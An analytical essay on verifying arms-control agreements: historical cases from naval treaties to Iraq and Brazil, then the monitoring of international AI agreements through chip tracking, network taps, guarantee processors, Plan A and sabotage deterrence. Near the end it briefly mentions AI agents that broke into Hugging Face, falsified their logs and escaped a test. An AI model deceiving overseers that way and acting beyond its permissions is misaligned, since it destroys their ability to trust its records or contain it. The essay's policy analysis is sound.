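A government would usually have to put people or instruments inside a rival's data centre to learn what the rival is doing there, and they could pick up other secrets as well. Even a state that isn't cheating could therefore worry, as the Soviet Union did, that inspectors would be spies. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this worry is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons.

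### Enough to catch cheating, but not much more

Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't agree to build fewer weapons, when two states could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply that way. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual explanation, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side look wherever it liked.

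In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to build weapons in secret. The watching state can offer a settlement, attack, or build up its own forces. An agreement lasts only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the watching state would rather attack or out-arm the other than keep the agreement. The tension between these two requirements is the transparency-security trade-off.

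If monitoring revealed only cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was, because the monitored state could safely allow as much monitoring as the other wanted. But the monitoring state can't convincingly promise to ignore whatever else it learns. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what other secrets are near the activity being limited. Inspectors enforcing a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium would visit a few large plants. Enforcing a ban on turning that material into warheads would require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would therefore see far more of the country's defences for the same chance of catching a violation.

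### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are considering an agreement. For each of them, complying is worth 10 points, cheating undetected is worth 16, being caught cheating is worth 4, and having no agreement is worth 6. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, cheating is worth

16 × (1 − p) + 4 × p = 16 − 12p

This falls to 10 when p is 0.5, so inspectors need at least an even chance of catching a cheat.

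Inspectors will also learn secrets. This makes the agreement less valuable, but it does not change the 0.5, because a state loses the secrets whether it complies or cheats. Each state has 6 points without an agreement, so it will sign only if it loses fewer than 4 points from the leaks.

Suppose a state that gives inspectors free access loses 1 point in secrets for every 10 percentage points this adds to the chance of catching a cheat. At a 50% chance, each state would lose 5 points, and both would refuse to sign even if neither ever meant to cheat. If they used a sensor that reduced the loss to 0.4 points for every 10 percentage points, each would lose only 2 points, and both would sign.

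Satellites help too. If they already catch 30% of violations, inspectors need to catch only two in seven of the rest.

| Method | Cost of leaks at 50% detection | Value of complying | Better than no agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with free access | 5 | 5 | No |
| Free access, plus satellites | 2.9 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Sensor | 2 | 8 | Yes |

Acceptable inspection is harder to arrange when cheating offers a larger gain. If undetected cheating were worth 28 points, the chance of detection would have to reach 75%. The sensor would then cause a loss of 3 points, which would still be acceptable, but free access would cause a loss of over 6, even with help from satellites.

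The example treats the harm from leaks as fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, leaks matter because of what the other state might do with the information, so the harm would be greater between states that expect to fight.

### Ships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their theory by comparing negotiations for which it predicts different results. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one.

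The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors. Allied inspectors in Germany had shown after 1919 that such supervision could work. But Britain did not want anyone to see how small its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". It was particularly afraid of inspection by France, which it had promised to help defend against Germany, because the French would have learned that the promise was worth little.

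The best comparison comes from the Cold War, because it involves the same two states and the same weapons. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar.

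In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant. It also devised a sensor to identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two governments knew that some violations might go undetected, but they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

The sensor was only part of the explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the new Soviet leadership decided that its generals' objections to inspection protected bureaucratic incompetence more than military strength. Vaynman later gave domestic change a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, her book on the design of arms control, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), says that uncertainty caused by new leaders or unrest can make agreements possible.

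Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures how important their cases are, but it does not mean that the trade-off caused 40% of arming.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up an inspection body, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed experts and equipment from governments, and the United States used it to spy for its own purposes. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had listened to Iraqi military communications under cover of the inspections. Coe and Vaynman also cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

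Saddam Hussein feared that inspections would help someone kill or overthrow him. He and his officials discuss this danger in recordings captured after the 2003 invasion. The office that hid his weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff could learn how to get past his guards. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places tied to his personal security.

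In February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, reached a compromise with Iraq under which diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. The visits took place, but the wider dispute resumed within months. In December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security forces that protected Saddam. UNSCOM never returned, and the body that replaced it employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

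Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided war with the United States. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. A 1998 US law made removing Saddam's government American policy, and even full inspections might not have satisfied leaders who wanted him gone for other reasons. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

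In principle, a neutral third party can avoid the trade-off by telling each side only whether the other is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be such a third party, but the CIA infiltrated it, which shows that neutral inspectors can also be used for spying.

### Brazil's hidden centrifuges

Brazil had a much better relationship with its inspectors. It had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it let the IAEA check its nuclear plants. But in 2004, as it prepared to enrich uranium at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, it kept screens around its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium. Brazil said its engineers had developed an unusually efficient design, and it feared competitors would get hold of it.

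The IAEA had to be sure that nobody could divert uranium or enrich it to the level needed for a bomb. Some outside experts suspected that the screens hid parts copied from European designs, which would have embarrassed Brazil without breaking its promise.

By the end of 2004, Brazil and the IAEA had reached a compromise. Inspectors would see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves. They could still measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant and take samples to show how far Brazil had enriched it. The agency gave up evidence about where the design had come from and had a less direct view of what the plant could do. But it could manage without seeing the centrifuges because its main concern was what happened to the uranium.

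### The biological weapons protocol

Negotiators did not achieve this with biological weapons. The 1972 convention banning them provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to expose cheating but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies worried about exposing how they made their products. The government also had classified research on defences against germ weapons to protect, and The New York Times revealed some of it that September.

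American officials thought the protocol would fail on both counts in the worked example, because the chance of detection was too small and leaks would do too much harm. The first objection was serious, since a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and its operators can clean it before inspectors arrive. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make a secret programme riskier and more expensive to hide.

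The draft already allowed hosts to cover up sensitive things during a visit, but a host could use this right to hide a weapon as well as a trade secret. The governments found no compromise. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiations, and a year later the members agreed only to hold annual meetings.

### The dispute over tracking chips

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would need to know where the data centres are, and a state could use the same information to bomb them. Coe and Vaynman use this problem to explain a gap in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. They argue that Iran might have refused a fuller agreement because inspectors at the bases could have gathered information for a later attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian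 nuclear sites, including some that IAEA inspectors had visited for years. The attackers already knew where these sites were, but Iran accused the agency of helping them and suspended cooperation with it. The agency denied the accusation.

AI chips have caused a similar quarrel, although no agreement on AI exists yet. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the original text would have required exported chips to support location checks within 180 days of becoming law. In one kind of check, a chip replies to a signal from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that computer.

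On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentioned the American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The regulator's notice, translated in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, also said that American experts considered the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely to be mature. These were grounds for suspicion but not evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a commercial reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's.

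Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control them, according to Fortune (2025). A few days later it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese. The post addressed both the Chinese and American governments, since it also urged American policymakers to drop the idea of building such controls into chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia called these controls a gift to hackers.

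The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the American proposal, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which adds that companies could also comply through site inspections or sworn statements.

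Support for the bill grew in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. He returned 11 days later. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software so the US Commerce Department could audit them. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

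By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one. In November, the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

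The bill would let the United States find chips but not switch them off. Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a law requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Whoever could withhold the licence could then disable the chip, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared.

Location checks on chips reveal almost nothing about how a company trains its models, so they should be among the easier kinds of monitoring to accept. But when the checks are used as an export control, American officials learn where other countries' chips are and disclose nothing in return. China is unlikely to accept the same system as part of a treaty if an American company or government agency runs it.

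Inspectors in China might also find things that the treaty did not cover. If Chinese developers are using banned Nvidia chips, as Will DePue claimed in November, an inspection would expose the smuggling even at a company that obeyed every limit on AI. China might refuse the inspection for that reason alone, and Washington would suspect a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that an agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. Such a rule would discourage stalling, but it could also repeat the American mistake in Iraq of treating resistance to inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons.

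### Why AI secrets are harder to protect than missiles

An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, and a government that stole the design would still need a factory. But in AI, an inspector could memorise a few lines describing a training method, and his government could try the method on chips it already owned.

An agreement may require inspectors to find out what a developer is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes much of the task as identifying which models, data and code a developer used, and these are also what a thief would want. At Resende, the IAEA could measure the uranium without examining the centrifuges, but AI inspectors may also have to check the developer's methods.

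Some checks reveal much less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the check could expose secret work in a data centre that is supposed to be idle, but it would help little in one that is busy all day answering customers' questions.

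The trade-off is worse because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) says that states generally want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. A ban on all large data centres would be fairly easy to check from outside, but it would prevent far more civilian use than a ban on certain kinds of training. Inspectors could check the narrower ban only from inside the data centres.

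Private companies own most of these secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms run the sites and have no role in security. AI developers are civilian firms, but the US military has used Claude to identify targets, and governments regard the companies' methods as part of their country's lead in AI.

Private ownership also means that some of the harm from an agreement falls on companies rather than on the government that signs it. In the worked example, an agreement is worth 4 points more to a country than having none. Suppose inspections leak secrets worth 3 points, all belonging to one company. The country still gains 1 point, so its government signs. The company loses 3 points and gets only a small share of the 4. It therefore has good reason to lobby against the agreement, as American drug companies had with the biological weapons protocol, or to keep its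 best methods away from the inspectors.

The government could compensate a company for a secret lost through inspection, but it would first have to find out what the secret was worth, and the company may not want to tell even its own government. The company could also lose secrets to domestic competitors. An inspector who visits OpenAI and then Anthropic could carry a method from one to the other, even if China learns nothing.

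## Agreements designed for parties that spy

There are four proposed ways to deal with the risk that inspectors under an AI agreement will also spy. The first is to use devices that reveal only whether a state is complying. The second is to publish the research, so that spies have little left to steal. The third is to replace a treaty with deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage a rival that goes too far. The fourth and most cautious is to agree only on steps that need little checking.

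| Approach | Cheating it can detect | Secrets it gives away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that give only a verdict | Forbidden work on known chips, if the devices are secure | Few | Key parts unfinished |
| Published research | Forbidden work in monitored data centres | Most training methods | One to two years for the monitoring equipment, by a supporter's estimate |
| Threat of sabotage | Whatever spies discover | None willingly | Partly available now |
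| Steps that need little checking | Almost none | What each government chooses to tell | Begun in 2026 |

### Devices that give only a verdict

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of monitoring, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself:

- security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips have run
- network taps, which are separate devices that copy data passing between chips
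- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work, including informants, interception and hacking

Spying is therefore part of the design. A country with a weak intelligence service could even rely on the United States and China to expose each other's cheating, because each would gain by doing so.

Inspectors using any of these layers have to answer four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work obey the rules? Did the developer's known chips do anything else? Does it have other chips somewhere? A careful cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If they catch 90% of three kinds of violation and 20% of the fourth, they will catch only about 20% of careful cheats. A second layer helps if it has different flaws from the first. Two layers that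 independently catch 50% and 60% of hidden chips would together catch 80%.

A network tap illustrates how such a check would work, from the chip to the final judgement. Suppose an agreement limits the training of new models, and a developer declares that it uses one of its data centres only to answer customers' questions.

1. The developer declares the model, code and data it used, in a form that keeps them confidential.
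2. Technicians attach a tap to each server. Both sides have agreed on the design. The developer's side scans the taps for hidden transmitters, and the inspectors seal them so that tampering leaves traces.
3. Each tap records a random sample of the data going in and out, including kernels, the small programs that AI chips execute. It cannot keep everything, because at 100 gigabytes per second it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.
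4. The samples go to a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers in a guarded room. The inspectors supply and run the computers, so the developer can't rig them. The developer's side controls what leaves the room, so the inspectors can't take the model home.
5. The inspectors rerun some of the kernels to confirm that they do what the developer claims, then compare the samples with the declared code. If the chips were secretly training a model, the samples should contain work that the declaration does not explain.
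6. Only the result leaves the room, ideally as a simple yes or no.

Nobody yet knows how to do the comparison in step 5 reliably. A tap between individual chips would capture more data than a tap on a whole server, but engineers would have to build it into the chipmaker's proprietary high-speed connections. If the data is encrypted, the tap is useless unless the developer shares the key.

Limiting how fast data can leave the guarded room also protects large secrets much better than small ones. Suppose the room leaks 1,000 bits per second through an undetected channel. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, while copying a 3,000-character description of a training method would take 24 seconds. A room that is secure enough for model weights may therefore still leak far too much to protect training methods.

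*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring an AI chip with a "guarantee processor", which sits in a sealed enclosure with the chip, between it and the outside world. The processor can sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without giving the exact amount. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret signing key so that nobody can use it to sign false statements. The device could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run that passes an agreed limit.

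China's internet regulator said it feared that Nvidia's products contained just such a device, one that can stop a chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could control the rules together, and that the design should be public so that everyone can examine it. But they also suggest that a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Any state that could delay the update would have power over the others' data centres.

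Crypto AG sold cipher machines that let intelligence agencies spy on the buyers. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose designs that assume each side will try something similar. An AI chip could have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one would then be of little use without a matching backdoor in the other. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They expect such duplication to be affordable, even if it raised the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10%.

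Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices very thoroughly, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone has tampered with 1,000 devices, this gives a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100 the chance is about 10%, and with a single device it is 0.1%. Sampling therefore has a fair chance of exposing a secret training programme that breaks the agreement, since such a programme needs a large number of chips. It is much worse at catching a state that uses the agreement to spy, because stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device.

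Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the main components could be ready "in the coming years". They were confident that some version would work but expected early versions to be less secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes readiness depend on pilot programmes, then test attacks by the best available experts, and finally mass production. Until that work has made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the technical layers.

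The record of existing security hardware supports this caution. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading chip companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Flaws in a chip's hardware usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, donors granted $4.1 million for research on flexible guarantees in 2024 and announced another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Governments have hardly begun to pay for this work, so slow progress so far is weak evidence of how long a serious effort would take.

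Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, because they need no new machines. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and OpenAI listed 287 to GPT-4. If, hypothetically, each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it and 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If a government confines the secret to 20 loyal people, the chance falls to 18%. AI that does more of the research will make such small teams more practical.

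### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to secrets. It presents its recommendations for governments, called Plan A, as a year-by-year scenario in which decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check the other's work. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek go on training models there, but under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes connections out of these sites so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades.

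Supporters give two figures for how complete this control could be. Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Neither figure is a count of chips already found, and the two measure different things, because a government can hide a large data centre and investigators can use sales records to trace a chip in a small one.

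Public researchers are still far from either figure. Epoch AI has traced only 78% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Governments with Nvidia's customer records and the right to inspect would trace more. But even if they reached 98.5%, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, enough for three very large data centres. The plan's writers had different intuitions about hidden projects, and *additional research for plan a* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty".

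They calculate that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This estimate assumes that progress requires a great deal of compute. The scenario therefore relies on adding chips, which a hidden project cannot easily match, and on efforts to slow the discovery of better algorithms, which a hidden project could use immediately.

The promise about research is "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research", which *total research transparency would be nice* quotes as the heart of the plan. A spy who stole a training method would then gain only what he could have read anyway. Inspectors could no longer reveal the most portable secrets, which would remove much of the trade-off between transparency and security. The weights would stay inside guarded buildings. Publication would also make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous discovery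 from its own government.

The country with the best methods gives up the most. Alexander thinks China would agree partly because it is behind, and an enforced tie would be an improvement. An American president could cite the same fact as a reason to refuse. Alexander replies that Washington has little control over the outcome while the race lasts, because any unilateral slowdown would let China catch up. This is a good reply to a president who wants to slow down, but it would not persuade one who thinks the United States can win safely, and Donald Trump has said he will not slow AI development. American companies would also lose valuable property.

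Open research also reaches people outside the agreement. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, answered that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter rules if they gained political support.

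Another participant also objected that if only Washington and Beijing knew the efficient method, each could run it in a hidden facility. The proposed secrecy would keep the method from terrorists but leave the two governments just as suspicious of each other. The disagreement depends on how likely such a method is. Publication does limited harm if powerful AI continues to need enormous data centres. But if it can soon run on a few hundred chips, neither openness nor secrecy between the two governments would keep the agreement stable for long.

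Plan A still relies on trust when someone has to decide what the evidence shows. If an auditor finds that 2,000 chips are missing from the records, somebody has to judge whether a clerk made a mistake or a ministry is building a secret site. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement only lets states see what others are doing. The scenario leaves them to bargain over which kinds of training to ban, and the most powerful states have the most say. Rodriguez and Cox present this as a strength, because each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, with no global regulator above them. These terms make powerful states more likely to sign but give weaker states less reason to.

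Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the equipment for monitoring whitesites would take one to two years to develop. He has recommended grants to organisations that are building it, so he knows the work but also has a stake in its success. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of several billion dollars, plus an extra 0.1% to 1% for each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million on a $10 billion data centre. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

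The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a stricter proposal in November 2025. Like Plan A, its draft treaty begins with the United States and China, tracks chips and limits the scale of training. But the treaty would stop dangerous progress instead of managing its speed, while letting people keep using today's AI. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, whereas Plan A would publish that research.

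A research ban gives states more to hide, and inspectors have less to look for because researchers can break the ban with only an idea and a small computer. The draft treaty also sets a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, far fewer than a satellite can detect. It therefore adds human sources to its technical checks. Each side may use its own intelligence services to look for violations, and the treaty protects people who report them.

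These two provisions may not help equally in every country. An engineer in California who reports a violation can hire a lawyer and talk to the press, but one in a Chinese state laboratory may have family whom no foreign government can protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular meetings in person between inspectors and staff. If everyone has to attend the meetings, attending does not mark anyone as an informer. A different weakness of intelligence work is that a recruit who reports a forbidden experiment can also copy the results.

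### Threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should rely on deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tried to build an AI that could dominate a rival great power, the rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that since both sides know this, neither should try.

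The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could use insiders or malware to spoil training runs, then openly attack power plants or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb data centres. The proposal recommends that states make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

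Deterrence needs no consent and no inspectors, and a state gives away no secret willingly. Everything depends on whether its rival's projects stay visible and vulnerable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful bid for dominance would be worth 10 points to a state and that a sabotaged one would cost it 5. Let q be the chance that the rival notices in time and succeeds in stopping it. The bid is worth

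10 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 10 − 15q

so the threat deters it only if q is above two-thirds. If the rival has an 80% chance of noticing in time and a 90% chance of success once it does, q is 72%, and the state holds back. Now suppose the state improves its security, so that sabotage succeeds only 70% of the time. Then q falls to 56%, and the bid becomes worthwhile.

The security improvement in this example might be entirely defensive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue groups, and many defences against criminal gangs also hinder foreign saboteurs. A government would have to secure its laboratories against everyone except its main rival, and it cannot do that precisely.

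Hiding or dispersing a project weakens the threat too. In 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a large, visible building. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a more determined weapons programme in secret. A state that expects attacks on its data centres has a similar reason to build smaller ones in tunnels, and AI work is easier to divide among sites than a reactor is to divide.

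Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see. To stop a rival's bid for dominance in AI, a state has to strike first, based on intelligence about the rival's research. It would need to know where the forbidden line is, but AI models improve gradually, and no single training run is clearly a bid for dominance. If one government draws the line at AI that automates most AI research and the other draws it at superintelligence, the second could cross the first's line while believing it was well within the limits. The two governments could discuss their lines in advance, but each would then know how close it could safely come to the other's.

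Sabotage could also escalate. If malware ruins a training run, the victim may not know who sent it or whether more will follow, and may retaliate against the wrong state. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power. A government might judge that its rival would never dare to do this, in which case the threat of bombing would not deter it, but it could be wrong and the rival might attack.

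Supporters reply that such dangers exist whether or not anyone writes them into a strategy. States already spy on each other's AI projects, and some would consider sabotage in an emergency, so clear warnings might be better than surprise. This is persuasive as advice for a crisis between governments that have no agreement. It is less persuasive as a substitute for an agreement, because it gives each government a reason to hide its most important work.

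Plan A includes a milder form of the same threat. Each side would put its newest data centres where the other could reach them, so a government that abandoned the deal might lose the computers it hoped to use. But under Plan A, auditors would already have checked what the data centres were for, which would make an attack based on a misunderstanding less likely.

### Starting with what needs little checking

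The United States and China have so far chosen a much less demanding kind of cooperation. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Neither measure requires them to limit model development or give outsiders access to a data centre, so a government can take part without revealing its training methods.

Washington and Moscow set good precedents for talking about accidents before agreeing on limits. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent collisions at sea. Each government wanted the other to understand its accidents correctly, and these agreements did not depend on checking what the other side had built.

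A warning helps only if the other side answers and believes it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. An incident caused by AI agents could be harder to explain, especially if the agents had falsified their logs, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. American officials might not know at first what had happened, and their Chinese counterparts would wonder whether the claim of missing records was an excuse.

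To convince Beijing, Washington might have to hand over details of the model, its instructions and the test it had escaped from. Some of those details would help China build better AI or find weaknesses in American systems. The channel reduces the trade-off between transparency and security but does not remove it. The two governments could agree in advance on a short list of facts to exchange, such as when an incident began, which networks it reached and how to block the agents.

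Trump and Xi reportedly promised in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This went further than a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. But outsiders could not easily check either promise, because they could not easily tell whether an officer had studied a target for an hour or approved the computer's suggestion in two seconds. A change in software could remove the officer, and the weapon would look the same from a satellite. The Shenzhen promise may still matter inside each country, because a general who opposes full automation can cite it.

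In a related approach, which some writers call "AI safety in parallel", each government adopts precautions for its own reasons, tells the other what it has done and learns from the other's experience. Neither has to promise anything. For example, both could require developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons. China would benefit from such a rule even if the United States had none, because a terrorist using a Chinese model could attack China.

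For example, suppose a country loses 2 points and gains 3 by taking a precaution, whatever other countries do. It comes out 1 point ahead and needs no agreement. Now suppose a stronger precaution takes 5 points from the country that adopts it, but two countries gain 3 points each. A country that adopts it alone ends up 2 points behind. If both adopt it, each gains 3 points from its own precaution and 3 from the other's, and comes out 1 point ahead. But each would come out 3 points ahead if only the other adopted it.

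Testing models and protecting their weights may often be among the less burdensome precautions. Slowing down the most advanced training probably is not, because the country that slows down bears most of the burden in lost advantage. Parallel action can therefore make dangerous models somewhat safer without ending the race that produces them. Its supporters can answer that it is available now, while a treaty that China and the United States would both sign and obey is not.

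It also gives intelligence services a useful job. If Chinese officials announce new safety tests, an American informant can report whether laboratories carry them out. Confirmation would give Washington more confidence in the next step without an inspection. If the informant reports that the tests aren't happening, Washington would learn that the announcement was meant for foreign audiences.

### Rehearsing among partners

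Partners could try out the monitoring equipment before rivals have to rely on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a pilot that has already done a small part of this. The UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests using security features in existing chips. These features let two parties combine a model and a set of questions without handing either over. However, a company and a friendly government's institute have little reason to cheat each other, and current versions of the features can probably be hacked.

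Nuclear arms control offers a more ambitious model. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked together on ways to confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead. Britain could not show its designs to Norway, which had promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing a nuclear state and British experts the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon's material. The two countries also built an "information barrier", a device that measured an object and displayed only whether it passed.

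An AI version could bring in partners that a later treaty would need anyway. Any check on chip production, for example, would have to happen partly in Taiwanese and Dutch factories. Japan and South Korea could test whether a tap on a data centre conceals a company's methods. A Japanese team could declare a mixture of permitted work and secretly train a small model, while a British team tried to detect the training. The British team would then try to steal the training method through the same equipment. The results would provide measurements of detection and leakage, where there are now mostly guesses.

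Such a trial would be a better test than it might seem, because partners spy on each other. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, would be a capable attacker, and a Japanese chipmaker has real secrets to lose. But partners have less reason than rivals to cheat on a limit, and they can settle a false alarm with a phone call. An intelligence service might also hide a flaw it found so that it could exploit it against China later. The organisers could make hiding a flaw riskier by inviting several services to attack the same device independently.

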